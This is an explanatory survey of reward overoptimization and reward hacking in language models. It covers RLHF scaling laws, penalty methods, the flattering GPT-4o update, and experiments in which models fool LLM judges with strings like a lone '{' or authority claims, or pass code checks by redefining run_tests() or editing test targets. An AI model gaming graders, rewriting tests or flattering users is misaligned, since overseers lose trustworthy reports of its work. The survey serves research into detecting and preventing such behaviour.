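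The best-known curves of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model is then trained to maximize the reward model's score, which is the proxy. The true objective would be people's own judgment, but measuring it along a whole curve takes more comparisons than researchers can usually collect.

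Gao and colleagues therefore used a larger reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They set aside a tenth of these labels for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They could then score any answer with both a proxy and the gold model.

### Two ways to push on a proxy

They optimized against each proxy by reinforcement learning and, separately, by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's parameters.

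We can calculate exactly how far this moves the policy. Rank all the answers a model might give to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be the share of its samples that score lower than a given answer. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, the density at u is n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the chosen answers gives

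KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. With n = 1,000, a one-in-a-million answer can reach at most one in a thousand, and a one-in-a-trillion answer stays below one in a billion. Any harm that best-of-n does on a typical prompt must therefore come from answers the starting policy already gives sometimes, so the exploits lie near that policy's ordinary behavior.

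Harm did occur. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its start. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a describes the early improvement, and b describes the later harm. Their values differ between the two methods and among proxy models. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

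| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a / (2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold gain at the peak | a² / (4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | a / b | exp(a/b) |

With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. The gain disappears at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt, so someone using best-of-n is much more likely to pass the peak than to lose the whole gain.

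Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. That is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. The reinforcement-learning formula is less secure because its slope is infinite at the start, where Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold.

Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, larger agents often harmed the true objective more. Two policy sizes are too few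 to establish whether language models differ from those agents.

### What the KL divergence leaves out

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Each update starts from the previous policy, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

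A distance of 10 nats can mean heavy optimization under one method and light optimization under another. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of phrasing, can add KL divergence without affecting the score from either reward model. Gao and colleagues also point out that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested a KL penalty in some of its reinforcement-learning runs. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the strength of the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. The paper cautions that this result could depend on its training settings.

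Simple noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose that the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Selecting answers with a proxy score x above average then raises the gold score by

x × (gold variance) / (gold variance + noise variance)

If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Optimization is then inefficient, but more of it never lowers the gold score. The gold score declines only if the proxy's errors depend on the kind of answer. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths that people compared, and the reward model may learn to prefer length. A policy that keeps lengthening its answers then leaves the range where longer is better. Gao and colleagues mention having seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

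Their gold model is also a limitation. It shows what happens when a proxy predicts the labels incorrectly, but it can't reveal cases where the labels themselves don't reflect what people want.

### What later experiments changed

The true objective can also rise and then fall under direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on the comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the gold score. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fit their results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length, a likely cause of the decline, changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but the decline remained and may even have become worse.

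In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to best-of-n with more recent models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They studied how the useful distance depends on the number of comparisons, M, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly.

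In their theoretical model, each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If K is the KL divergence and p is the chance that an answer in the comparison data suits a new prompt, then

true gain ≤ s × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The term with K explains why Gao's curves initially rise roughly with the square root of the divergence. At 5.9 nats, the formula allows a gain of 3.4 standard deviations, close to the 3.2 by which the best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean on average. The term with M is there because the proxy has information only about the answers included in its comparisons. Once K exceeds that term, moving farther cannot raise the limit on the gain. Ten times as many comparisons raise that threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

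The experimental results were consistent with this slow growth. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, a curve based on √(ln M) explained between 95 and 99 percent of the variation in the highest gold gain, depending on the proxy's size and the noise in the labels. A curve based on ln M did almost as well. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, it explained 99.0 percent of the variation, compared with 99.2 percent for the √(ln M) curve. The results are therefore stronger evidence that returns diminish quickly than that they follow a particular formula.

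Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that the starting policy had already written, and never trained a policy against their proxies. Their work therefore updates the earlier best-of-n result but does not test the reinforcement-learning result on newer models.

### Why a proxy first helps and then harms

Long tasks with many actions can show the same rise and fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with geometry. ("Goodhart's law" is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

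A policy's occupancy measure can be treated as a point in a space with one coordinate for each pair of situation and action. The points that policies can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. A policy's return is the sum of occupancy times reward over all the pairs, so every reward function has one direction in which the return rises fastest. The smaller the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, the more closely the two rewards agree.

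In a simple example, an agent repeatedly chooses among job A, job B and idling. The proxy reward is 2 for A and 1 for B, the true reward is 1 for A and 2 for B, and both are 0 for idling. The achievable occupancy measures form a triangle, and the agent starts at its center, dividing its time equally among the three options.

| Stage | Time on A | Time on B | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
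| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reaches the side of the triangle | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Proxy maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Along the steepest path, the agent first replaces idle time with time on A, which raises both the proxy and the true return. Once no idle time is left, it can do more of A only by doing less of B. This raises the proxy further but lowers the true return until its earlier gain is gone.

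The general case works the same way. If the angle is less than 90 degrees and the policy starts inside the polytope, the first stretch of the path always raises the true return. When the path hits a side, it continues along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true return. The proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks as the path turns, so a longer path carries more risk.

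The result is similar along a smoother path, where designers gradually weaken a KL penalty for departing from the starting policy and the agent adopts the optimal policy at each penalty strength. Its true return peaks at 1.15, only 0.27 nats from the start, then falls back to 1 as the distance approaches 1.1 nats.

Karwowski and colleagues turned the geometry into a rule for stopping early. Designers have to supply an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

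proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction

In the example, subtracting each reward's average leaves (1, 0, −1) for the proxy and (0, 1, −1) for the true reward. The angle between them is 60 degrees and the proxy's length is 1.41, so the threshold is 1.22. The proxy return rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by only 0.71 on the second, so the rule stops the agent exactly at its highest true return. But if the proxy had been perfect and the designers had still allowed for an error of 60 degrees, the rule would have stopped the agent at a return of 1.67 when it could have reached 2.

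The experiments used small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true return eventually dropped in 19.3 percent of experiments. The stopping rule prevented the drop every time, but it reduced the reward by 10 to 44 percent on average, depending on the environment.

The 19.3 percent figure is not an estimate for real projects, because nobody designed these proxies to capture a goal. Karwowski and colleagues also used a planning algorithm that knows the whole environment, so it could not miss an exploit through unlucky sampling. They therefore measured the effect of increasing optimization pressure without the difficulty of search. A trained policy may never reach the side of the polytope where the true objective starts to fall.

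### Penalties on actions and penalties on situations

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether penalizing movement away from a base policy can keep the early gains and avoid the later harm. They used five settings: traffic control, epidemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a chatbot trained by RLHF, and a small illustrative gridworld. In all five, proxy and true reward were correlated under the base policy. When they optimized the proxy without the penalty, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's.

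They then compared the usual RLHF penalty, which is based on the two policies' probabilities for each action, with one based on their occupancy measures. Because they could not compute occupancy measures directly, they trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behavior and estimated the divergence from its output.

Penalties on occupancy led to better true reward in every environment. In some of them, Laidlaw and colleagues found it hard to set an action penalty that both prevented hacking and left room for real improvement. Results with chi-squared divergence tended to depend less on the strength of the penalty than results with KL divergence, and the true reward was often higher. For the chatbot, the action and occupancy distances are the same, so only the choice of divergence could matter.

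A short derivation explains why occupancy is the better quantity to limit. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error averages zero under the base policy, has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Let G be the new policy's gain in proxy reward and C the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error can't rise by more than √C. Therefore

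true gain ≥ ( G − √(1 − r²) × √C ) / r

Maximizing the right-hand side means maximizing proxy reward minus a penalty on √C, which is the method Laidlaw and colleagues propose. With a correlation of 0.8, the policy is guaranteed to beat the base policy whenever G exceeds 0.6 × √C.

The difference per action offers no such guarantee by itself, because small differences add up. The walker that leaned to the right changed by only 0.02 nats per step and still ended up far from where it used to. An action penalty can also be too strict. If two actions lead to the same place, it penalizes a policy for switching from one to the other, even though the switch has no consequences. A penalty on the situations alone would be zero in that case.

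The guarantee also becomes useless for behavior that the base policy never shows. If the new policy ever visits a situation that the base policy never does, C is infinite. The correlation contains no information about such situations, so a proxy can be excellent by this definition and still be completely wrong there.

A follow-up asks for more caution. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the fact that many possible true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Solving for that worst reward gives

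true gain ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(C − G²)

With r = 0.8 and both G and C equal to 0.5, the new formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.095 to 0.100 standard deviations. Both guarantees become positive when G exceeds √(1 − r²) × √C, so the new formula doesn't guarantee improvement for any policy that the old one didn't, but it can rank policies differently.

In five environments, Liu and colleagues' method achieved higher worst-case returns than the earlier penalty, which is unsurprising because it optimizes worst-case return. They also report higher average reward and less variation across a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence that the method helps.

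### When the starting policy is weak

Every penalty of this kind lowers a policy's score as it moves away from its start, whether it moves toward an exploit or toward competence. This is a serious problem when the starting policy is bad at the task. Suppose an untrained robot arm flips a brick in one attempt out of ten and stacks it on another brick in one out of a million. A policy that always flips is at least 2.3 nats from the start, and one that always stacks is at least 13.8. A penalty just strong enough to cancel the reward for always flipping would also outweigh the reward for always stacking, unless the stacking reward were at least six times as large.

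Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, accept that a KL penalty can work for language models that start from a good policy. Their method is for tasks without a good starting policy, and it changes the proxy instead of restraining the agent. The agent first trains on the proxy. A judge then compares its runs with runs of a reference policy, and a network learns a correction to the reward from these comparisons. When the proxy ranked two runs wrongly, the network's training favors lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's. The agent trains on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats.

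The reference policy serves only as a comparison, so a mediocre one doesn't limit how well the agent can perform. On benchmark tasks from Pan and colleagues' work, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons. But a program generated the judge's preferences from the true reward, so the experiments don't test how well people would notice an exploit. The method also requires the agent to find an exploit before anyone can correct it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital.

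### How a small distance can hide a huge proxy reward

KL divergence is an average over everything a policy does, so a policy can remain very close to its start while occasionally doing something that used to be almost impossible. Suppose that the starting policy gives a certain output once in a billion samples, and that a new policy gives it 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is

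0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.15 nats

This KL divergence is smaller than that of best-of-2 sampling, even though the output has become ten million times as common. If the proxy mistakenly gives the output a score of a million, the average proxy reward rises by 10,000, but the true reward doesn't rise at all if the output is no better than an ordinary answer.

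*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether such policies exist depends on the tail of the proxy reward, meaning how quickly high scores become rare under the starting policy. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

For example, let the chance of a score above t be 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion samples. Raising their frequency to 1 percent adds about 15 to the average score, because scores above 1,000 average 1,500, and moves the policy 0.15 nats from its start, as before. Scores above a million occur once in 10^18 samples. Raising their frequency to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but moves the policy only 0.0003 nats. A policy can therefore get the same gain while staying as close to its start as we like, if the scores it makes more frequent are rare and high enough.

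With a light tail, this trick fails. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), using scores above 1,000 to raise the average by 15 requires a KL divergence of about 14.9 nats, and using even higher scores doesn't reduce that. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, a small divergence allows only a small gain. They also prove that if the proxy's error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough makes the true reward arbitrarily high.

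These theorems are about which policies exist within a given distance. Training would still have to find the one-in-a-billion output, which takes about a billion samples unless training on something else makes it more common first. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. So an exploit can be isolated even when the KL divergence is small.

One study tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

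Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so the study also used a search that changes tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, while the chatbot's average was 0.33. The chatbot's chance of writing that sequence was about one in 10^582. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would lie 13.35 nats from the chatbot and gain only about 0.02 points. A policy could gain much more reward at the same distance by giving the chatbot's better ordinary answers more often. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a higher-scoring one may exist.

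The declining gold scores in Gao's experiments suggest that light tails alone don't prevent harm. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the proxy's errors depend on the quality of the answer, and they construct a case to show how. True quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For answers between −1 and 1, the proxy adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, and it scores all other answers perfectly. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality. But someone who keeps only the highest-scoring answers gets mediocre ones, because about one sample in 800 is a mediocre answer with a proxy score of 6 or more, while only about one in a billion is an excellent answer that scores that high.

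### An update that flattered its users

User ratings helped push ChatGPT toward an exploit close to its ordinary behavior. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The following week, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

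Flattery was probably close to the model's earlier behavior. A chatbot that sometimes agrees too readily already produces flattering answers that training can reward, and users can easily prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI's remark that another signal had been restraining the tendency also suggests that it existed before the update. OpenAI did not publish how often the old and new versions flattered users, or the KL divergence between them, so calling the behavior "near" is an inference.

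A change like this can be small by any average measure and still affect many people. In an invented example, if the share of flattering answers rose from 2 to 6 percent, the divergence could be as low as 0.03 nats, but every 100 million answers would include 4 million more flattering ones.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But what users like in the moment is close to what the ratings had rewarded, so the trial shared some of the proxy's flaws. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release tested specifically for flattery.

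## How often language models produce an exploit before training rewards it

Few developers measure how often a model produces an exploit before training starts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, however, Lyu, Zhao and Qin sampled a language model before reinforcement learning to measure how often it produced each exploit. They also measured how often an automatic judge would accept each one, and used the two rates to predict which exploit the model would find first during training.

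### Fourteen ways to fool a judge

Each judge is a language model that compares a submitted answer to a math problem with the correct answer and accepts or rejects it. Lyu and colleagues used seven judges. Six had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 93 to 99 percent on the policy's ordinary work, and the seventh was not measured this way.

Some of these judges also accept answers that contain no mathematics. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 such patterns from earlier research, including a lone "{", a string of random characters, the single word "True", the phrase "Thought process:" with nothing after it, a fake system notice, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, accepted the "{" on 63 percent of test problems. The model it was built from was less accurate on ordinary answers but accepted the "{" on only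 13 percent. The largest judge, with 35 billion parameters, accepted the "{" on 85 percent of problems but rejected almost every other pattern. A small judge called xVerify accepted almost none of the patterns.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes such answers. It answered 21,845 problems eight times each, and only 19 of the 174,760 answers fit any of the 14 patterns, or about 1 in 9,200. A training step draws 256 answers, so even a judge that accepted every pattern would reward a pattern answer about once every 36 steps. Three control runs that started without planted exploits showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A fourth, against a different judge, also showed none, and only five of its 76,800 answers fit a pattern.

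Since nothing happened at the patterns' natural rates, Lyu and colleagues raised those rates. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the training examples (6, 24 or 80). They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages so that every pattern had each one once. This changed how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

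The study had 36 main runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, two problem sets (hard and easy), and the three versions of the policy. Nine tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test answers that were wrong, fit the pattern, and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

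### Which exploit comes first

Twelve of the main runs ended in exploitation. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded samples per step. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often came first in only 2.

Lyu and colleagues then planted just two patterns at a time, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors pointed to different winners. In one of these runs, the policy claimed special authority for its answer in 2.13 percent of samples, and the judge accepted this 61 percent of the time. It asserted without any working that the answer was correct in 0.59 percent of samples, and the judge accepted this 90 percent of the time. The exposures are

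claim of authority: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 per step

bare assertion: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 per step

and the claim of authority did take off first, at step 60. Exposure named the first exploit in all six runs of this type. These are better evidence than the main runs because Lyu and colleagues recorded the predictions in advance and the planted answers made up less than 4 percent of the fine-tuning data, compared with about a quarter in the main runs.

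Acceptance rate alone was almost as good as exposure at a different task, predicting which patterns a run would exploit at all. Across the runs with the first four judges, it ranked a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent for exposure. A developer who only wants to know whether a judge is dangerous could therefore learn a lot without sampling the policy.

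In the main runs, no pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92 led to exploitation. Of the 21 runs with planted patterns and hard problems, 13 had a pattern that started at or above that level, and 12 of those 13 runs ended in exploitation. None of the other 8 runs did.

The threshold probably depends on the length of the runs. Lyu and colleagues fitted the onset of the first exploit with

onset in steps ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

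so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait, in line with the 1/p takeover time derived earlier for ordinary gradient ascent. By the time an exploit took off, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded samples of it. At an exposure of 1.92, the formula puts the onset near step 144. At an exposure of 1, it gives step 281, close to the end of a 300-step run, and a slower exploit would not have had time to show itself.

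At the natural rate of 0.028 rewarded samples per step, the same formula gives an onset after about 11,000 steps, or 2.9 million answers. This extrapolates far beyond the data and generously assumes that all 19 natural cases belonged to a single pattern that the judge always accepted. Planted patterns also tended to fade when the judge did not reward them. But the calculation shows that 300 steps without onset are weak evidence about a much longer run.

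These results come from one small policy, and the 12 main runs with exploitation began from only three fine-tuned starting points. The detectors matched only known patterns, so they could miss new exploits that a larger model might find. Fine-tuning set the starting frequencies, so the experiment shows what happens once a model produces an exploit at a given rate, but not how models come to produce it.

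### When a better exploit overtakes the first

In six runs, a second pattern became much more frequent after the first had, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. Initial exposure did not predict this. In three of these runs, the later exploit started at only 0.9 to 1.5 rewarded samples per step.

The training update explains why "{" spread first and "Thought process:" later replaced it. The update makes a pattern more common, on average, when the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in the group. In two of the runs, the judge accepted about 22 percent of the policy's answers at the start, compared with 69 percent of "{" answers and 86 percent of "Thought process:" answers. Both patterns could therefore spread, and "{" did so first because the policy produced it about four times as often. Once "{" answers filled most of each group, the average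 acceptance rate approached 69 percent, so they had little advantage left, while "Thought process:" answers were still accepted more often than average. "Thought process:" began to spread quickly 10 steps after "{" did in one run and 130 steps after in the other, and had replaced "{" by step 300.

Training can reinforce the better exploit only if the policy keeps sampling it. In the run where the claim of authority became the dominant exploit, the bare assertion had a higher acceptance rate but disappeared from the outputs, so training could no longer reward it and the claim of authority remained dominant until the end.

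### Why hard problems make exploits more likely

Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, compared with five to seven for the easy problems. It appeared in seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, each time only on the hard problems. Some patterns did not spread on easy problems even with an exposure as high as 9.4.

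GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f and accepts a share q of all answers, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

(f − q) / √( q × (1 − q) )

A pattern with f = 0.61 has an average advantage of 0.39 / 0.41 = 0.94 on hard problems, where q = 0.22, and −0.03 / 0.48 = −0.06 on easy problems, where q = 0.64. The update would strongly reinforce the pattern on hard problems and slightly suppress it on easy ones, even though the policy produces it and the judge accepts it equally often in both. Multiplying this average advantage by the starting frequency separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did. However, the hard and easy problems came from somewhat different collections, so they may differ in more than difficulty.

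Programming problems give a similar result. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on coding exercises. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its answer. If the answer defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real tests, and the answer could pass without solving the problem. They did not tell the model about this loophole or train it on examples of it.

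Wong and colleagues trained the model ten times on each set of problems for 400 steps, using 16 problems and 16 answers per problem at each step. On the hard set, where the model started with a 20 percent success rate, hacking came to dominate all ten runs without any safeguard. By their criterion, this usually meant that hacks outnumbered correct answers. On an easier set, where the model started at 49 percent, hacking came to dominate six of the ten runs, on average about 70 steps later. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have kept hacking from dominating some runs rather than merely delaying it.

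Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a different relationship with difficulty. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write short texts that followed rules about length, vocabulary and punctuation. It also secretly rewarded any text that contained the word "silver". The table shows how long it took for the word to appear in half of all texts.

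| What the visible score required | How the visible score behaved | Steps until half of texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Passing every rule | Stuck near zero | 38 |
| Passing only the easiest rule | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one rule | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

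Hacking was fastest when the visible task was impossible, but it was also fairly fast when the task was trivial, whereas Lyu and colleagues' easy problems discouraged it. The difference comes from the rewards. Lyu and colleagues' judge gives a fooling answer the same reward as a correct one, so a policy that already solves most problems gains little by cheating. The bonus for "silver" is added to the visible score, so when every text gets full marks on the visible task, only the bonus separates them and training favors the texts that earn it. Prime Intellect reports one figure per setting without error bars, so small differences, such as 47 against 51 steps, may be noise.

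### How fine-tuning brings an exploit within reach

Lyu and colleagues planted exploits deliberately, but developers can also introduce them by accident when they train a model on text written by another model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one with the puzzle and one with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that any answer passes.

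Eight models were first trained directly with reinforcement learning, using 32 puzzles per step and eight answers to each puzzle. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

Next, they collected about 16,000 worked solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. O4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and these cases passed the filter because cheating also passes the test. About 190 of the remaining examples (1.2 percent) showed hacking. Models fine-tuned on this data still almost never hacked at first, but most of the susceptible ones started to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The hacking rate peaked between 80 and 90 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while two smaller models stayed below 20 percent and Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero.

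In a repeat of the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with every hacking example removed before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of puzzles. This is strong evidence that, for this model, the few hacking examples caused hacking to take over in the original experiment.

The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. In another experiment, the data contained 2,000 examples in total, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent showed hacking. Models generally began hacking earlier when the share was higher. Even at the lowest share, with only 100 hacking examples, Llama 3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent, whereas it had stayed below 20 percent with the 190 in the larger set. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with demonstrations that were 10 percent hacks, and there too the model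 quickly learned to exploit the proxy reward during reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning may also determine which exploit a model finds. After imitating o4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by disabling the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target instead. In one answer, it failed to reach 57, got 175, remarked that the problem might contain an error, and submitted 175 as the new target. This differs only slightly from an ordinary failed attempt, in which the model would submit its best calculation and leave the target alone. The two models also differ in size, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the examples.

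Khalifa and colleagues don't give precise starting frequencies, and the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data predicts them only roughly. In Lyu and colleagues' two-pattern runs, patterns that made up 2 percent of the fine-tuning data appeared in 1.9 to 2.6 percent of the policy's answers, but patterns that made up 1 percent appeared in only 0.4 to 0.7 percent. If the 1.2 percent in the puzzle data gave a starting frequency of 0.4 to 1.2 percent, each step of 256 answers would have included about one to three hacks.

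### Models that could cheat but seldom did

A model may be able to exploit a loophole and still not sample the exploit. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each problem has a flawed checker and a hint about the flaw, written to look like part of a specification or an error message. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems in many ways. Unless the prompt told them to look for hacks, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that were faulty but passed an incomplete set of tests.

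Fine-tuned models showed a similar gap between finding exploits when told to and using them unprompted. EleutherAI trained several models on 371 examples covering half of the exploit types and tested them on the other half. When told to look for exploits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b both found about 35 percent of them. Without this instruction, GPT-OSS-20b used about 25 percent, while the Qwen model used fewer than 5 percent. EleutherAI's post does not report how often the models cheated before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the slow runs failed because the models produced too few exploits to learn from.

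Results from a later model support that explanation. EleutherAI's *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026) describes a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters that was deliberately trained to have a known tendency to exploit checkers. During reinforcement learning on problems rich in three types of exploit, the model shifted to almost total exploitation within tens of steps. It did not do so when such problems made up only a small part of the training set. Both runs used the same model, but the second training set gave it fewer opportunities to earn a reward by cheating.

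### Early exploits that looked accidental

In a separate study, EleutherAI saved copies of GPT-OSS-20b at successive points in training and counted the exploits each copy produced. The group trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on examples of cheating instead of reinforcement learning, and tested it on types of exploit absent from those examples. Every problem included a hint with enough information to carry out the exploit.

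| Checkpoint | Exploits among all answers | Exploits of the four types that appeared latest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0 |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0 |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 76 | 35% | 33% |
| 100 | 44% | 39% |
| 228 | 61% | 44% |

The first rate is based on only two observed exploits. Each zero is based on 3,968 answers (64 for each of 62 problems), so at 95 percent confidence the true rate could have been as high as about 1 in 1,300. The late types were generally more complicated than the early ones.

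EleutherAI then searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". None of these words appeared in 62.5 percent of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, compared with 16.7 percent of the 192 at checkpoint 44. Most of the early exploits looked accidental, because ordinary reasoning about the problem happened to produce a program that the checker wrongly accepted. A word search can miss a plan that the model phrases differently, but the change is large.

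If this also holds in reinforcement learning, an exploit can be close to ordinary behavior even when the model never reasons toward it. Training rewards a lucky mistake as much as a deliberate trick, so both count as exposure to the exploit. But the study cannot show that reinforcement learning goes through the same stages, because its examples taught the model to cheat directly and its hints probably made accidental exploits more common than in ordinary coding tasks.

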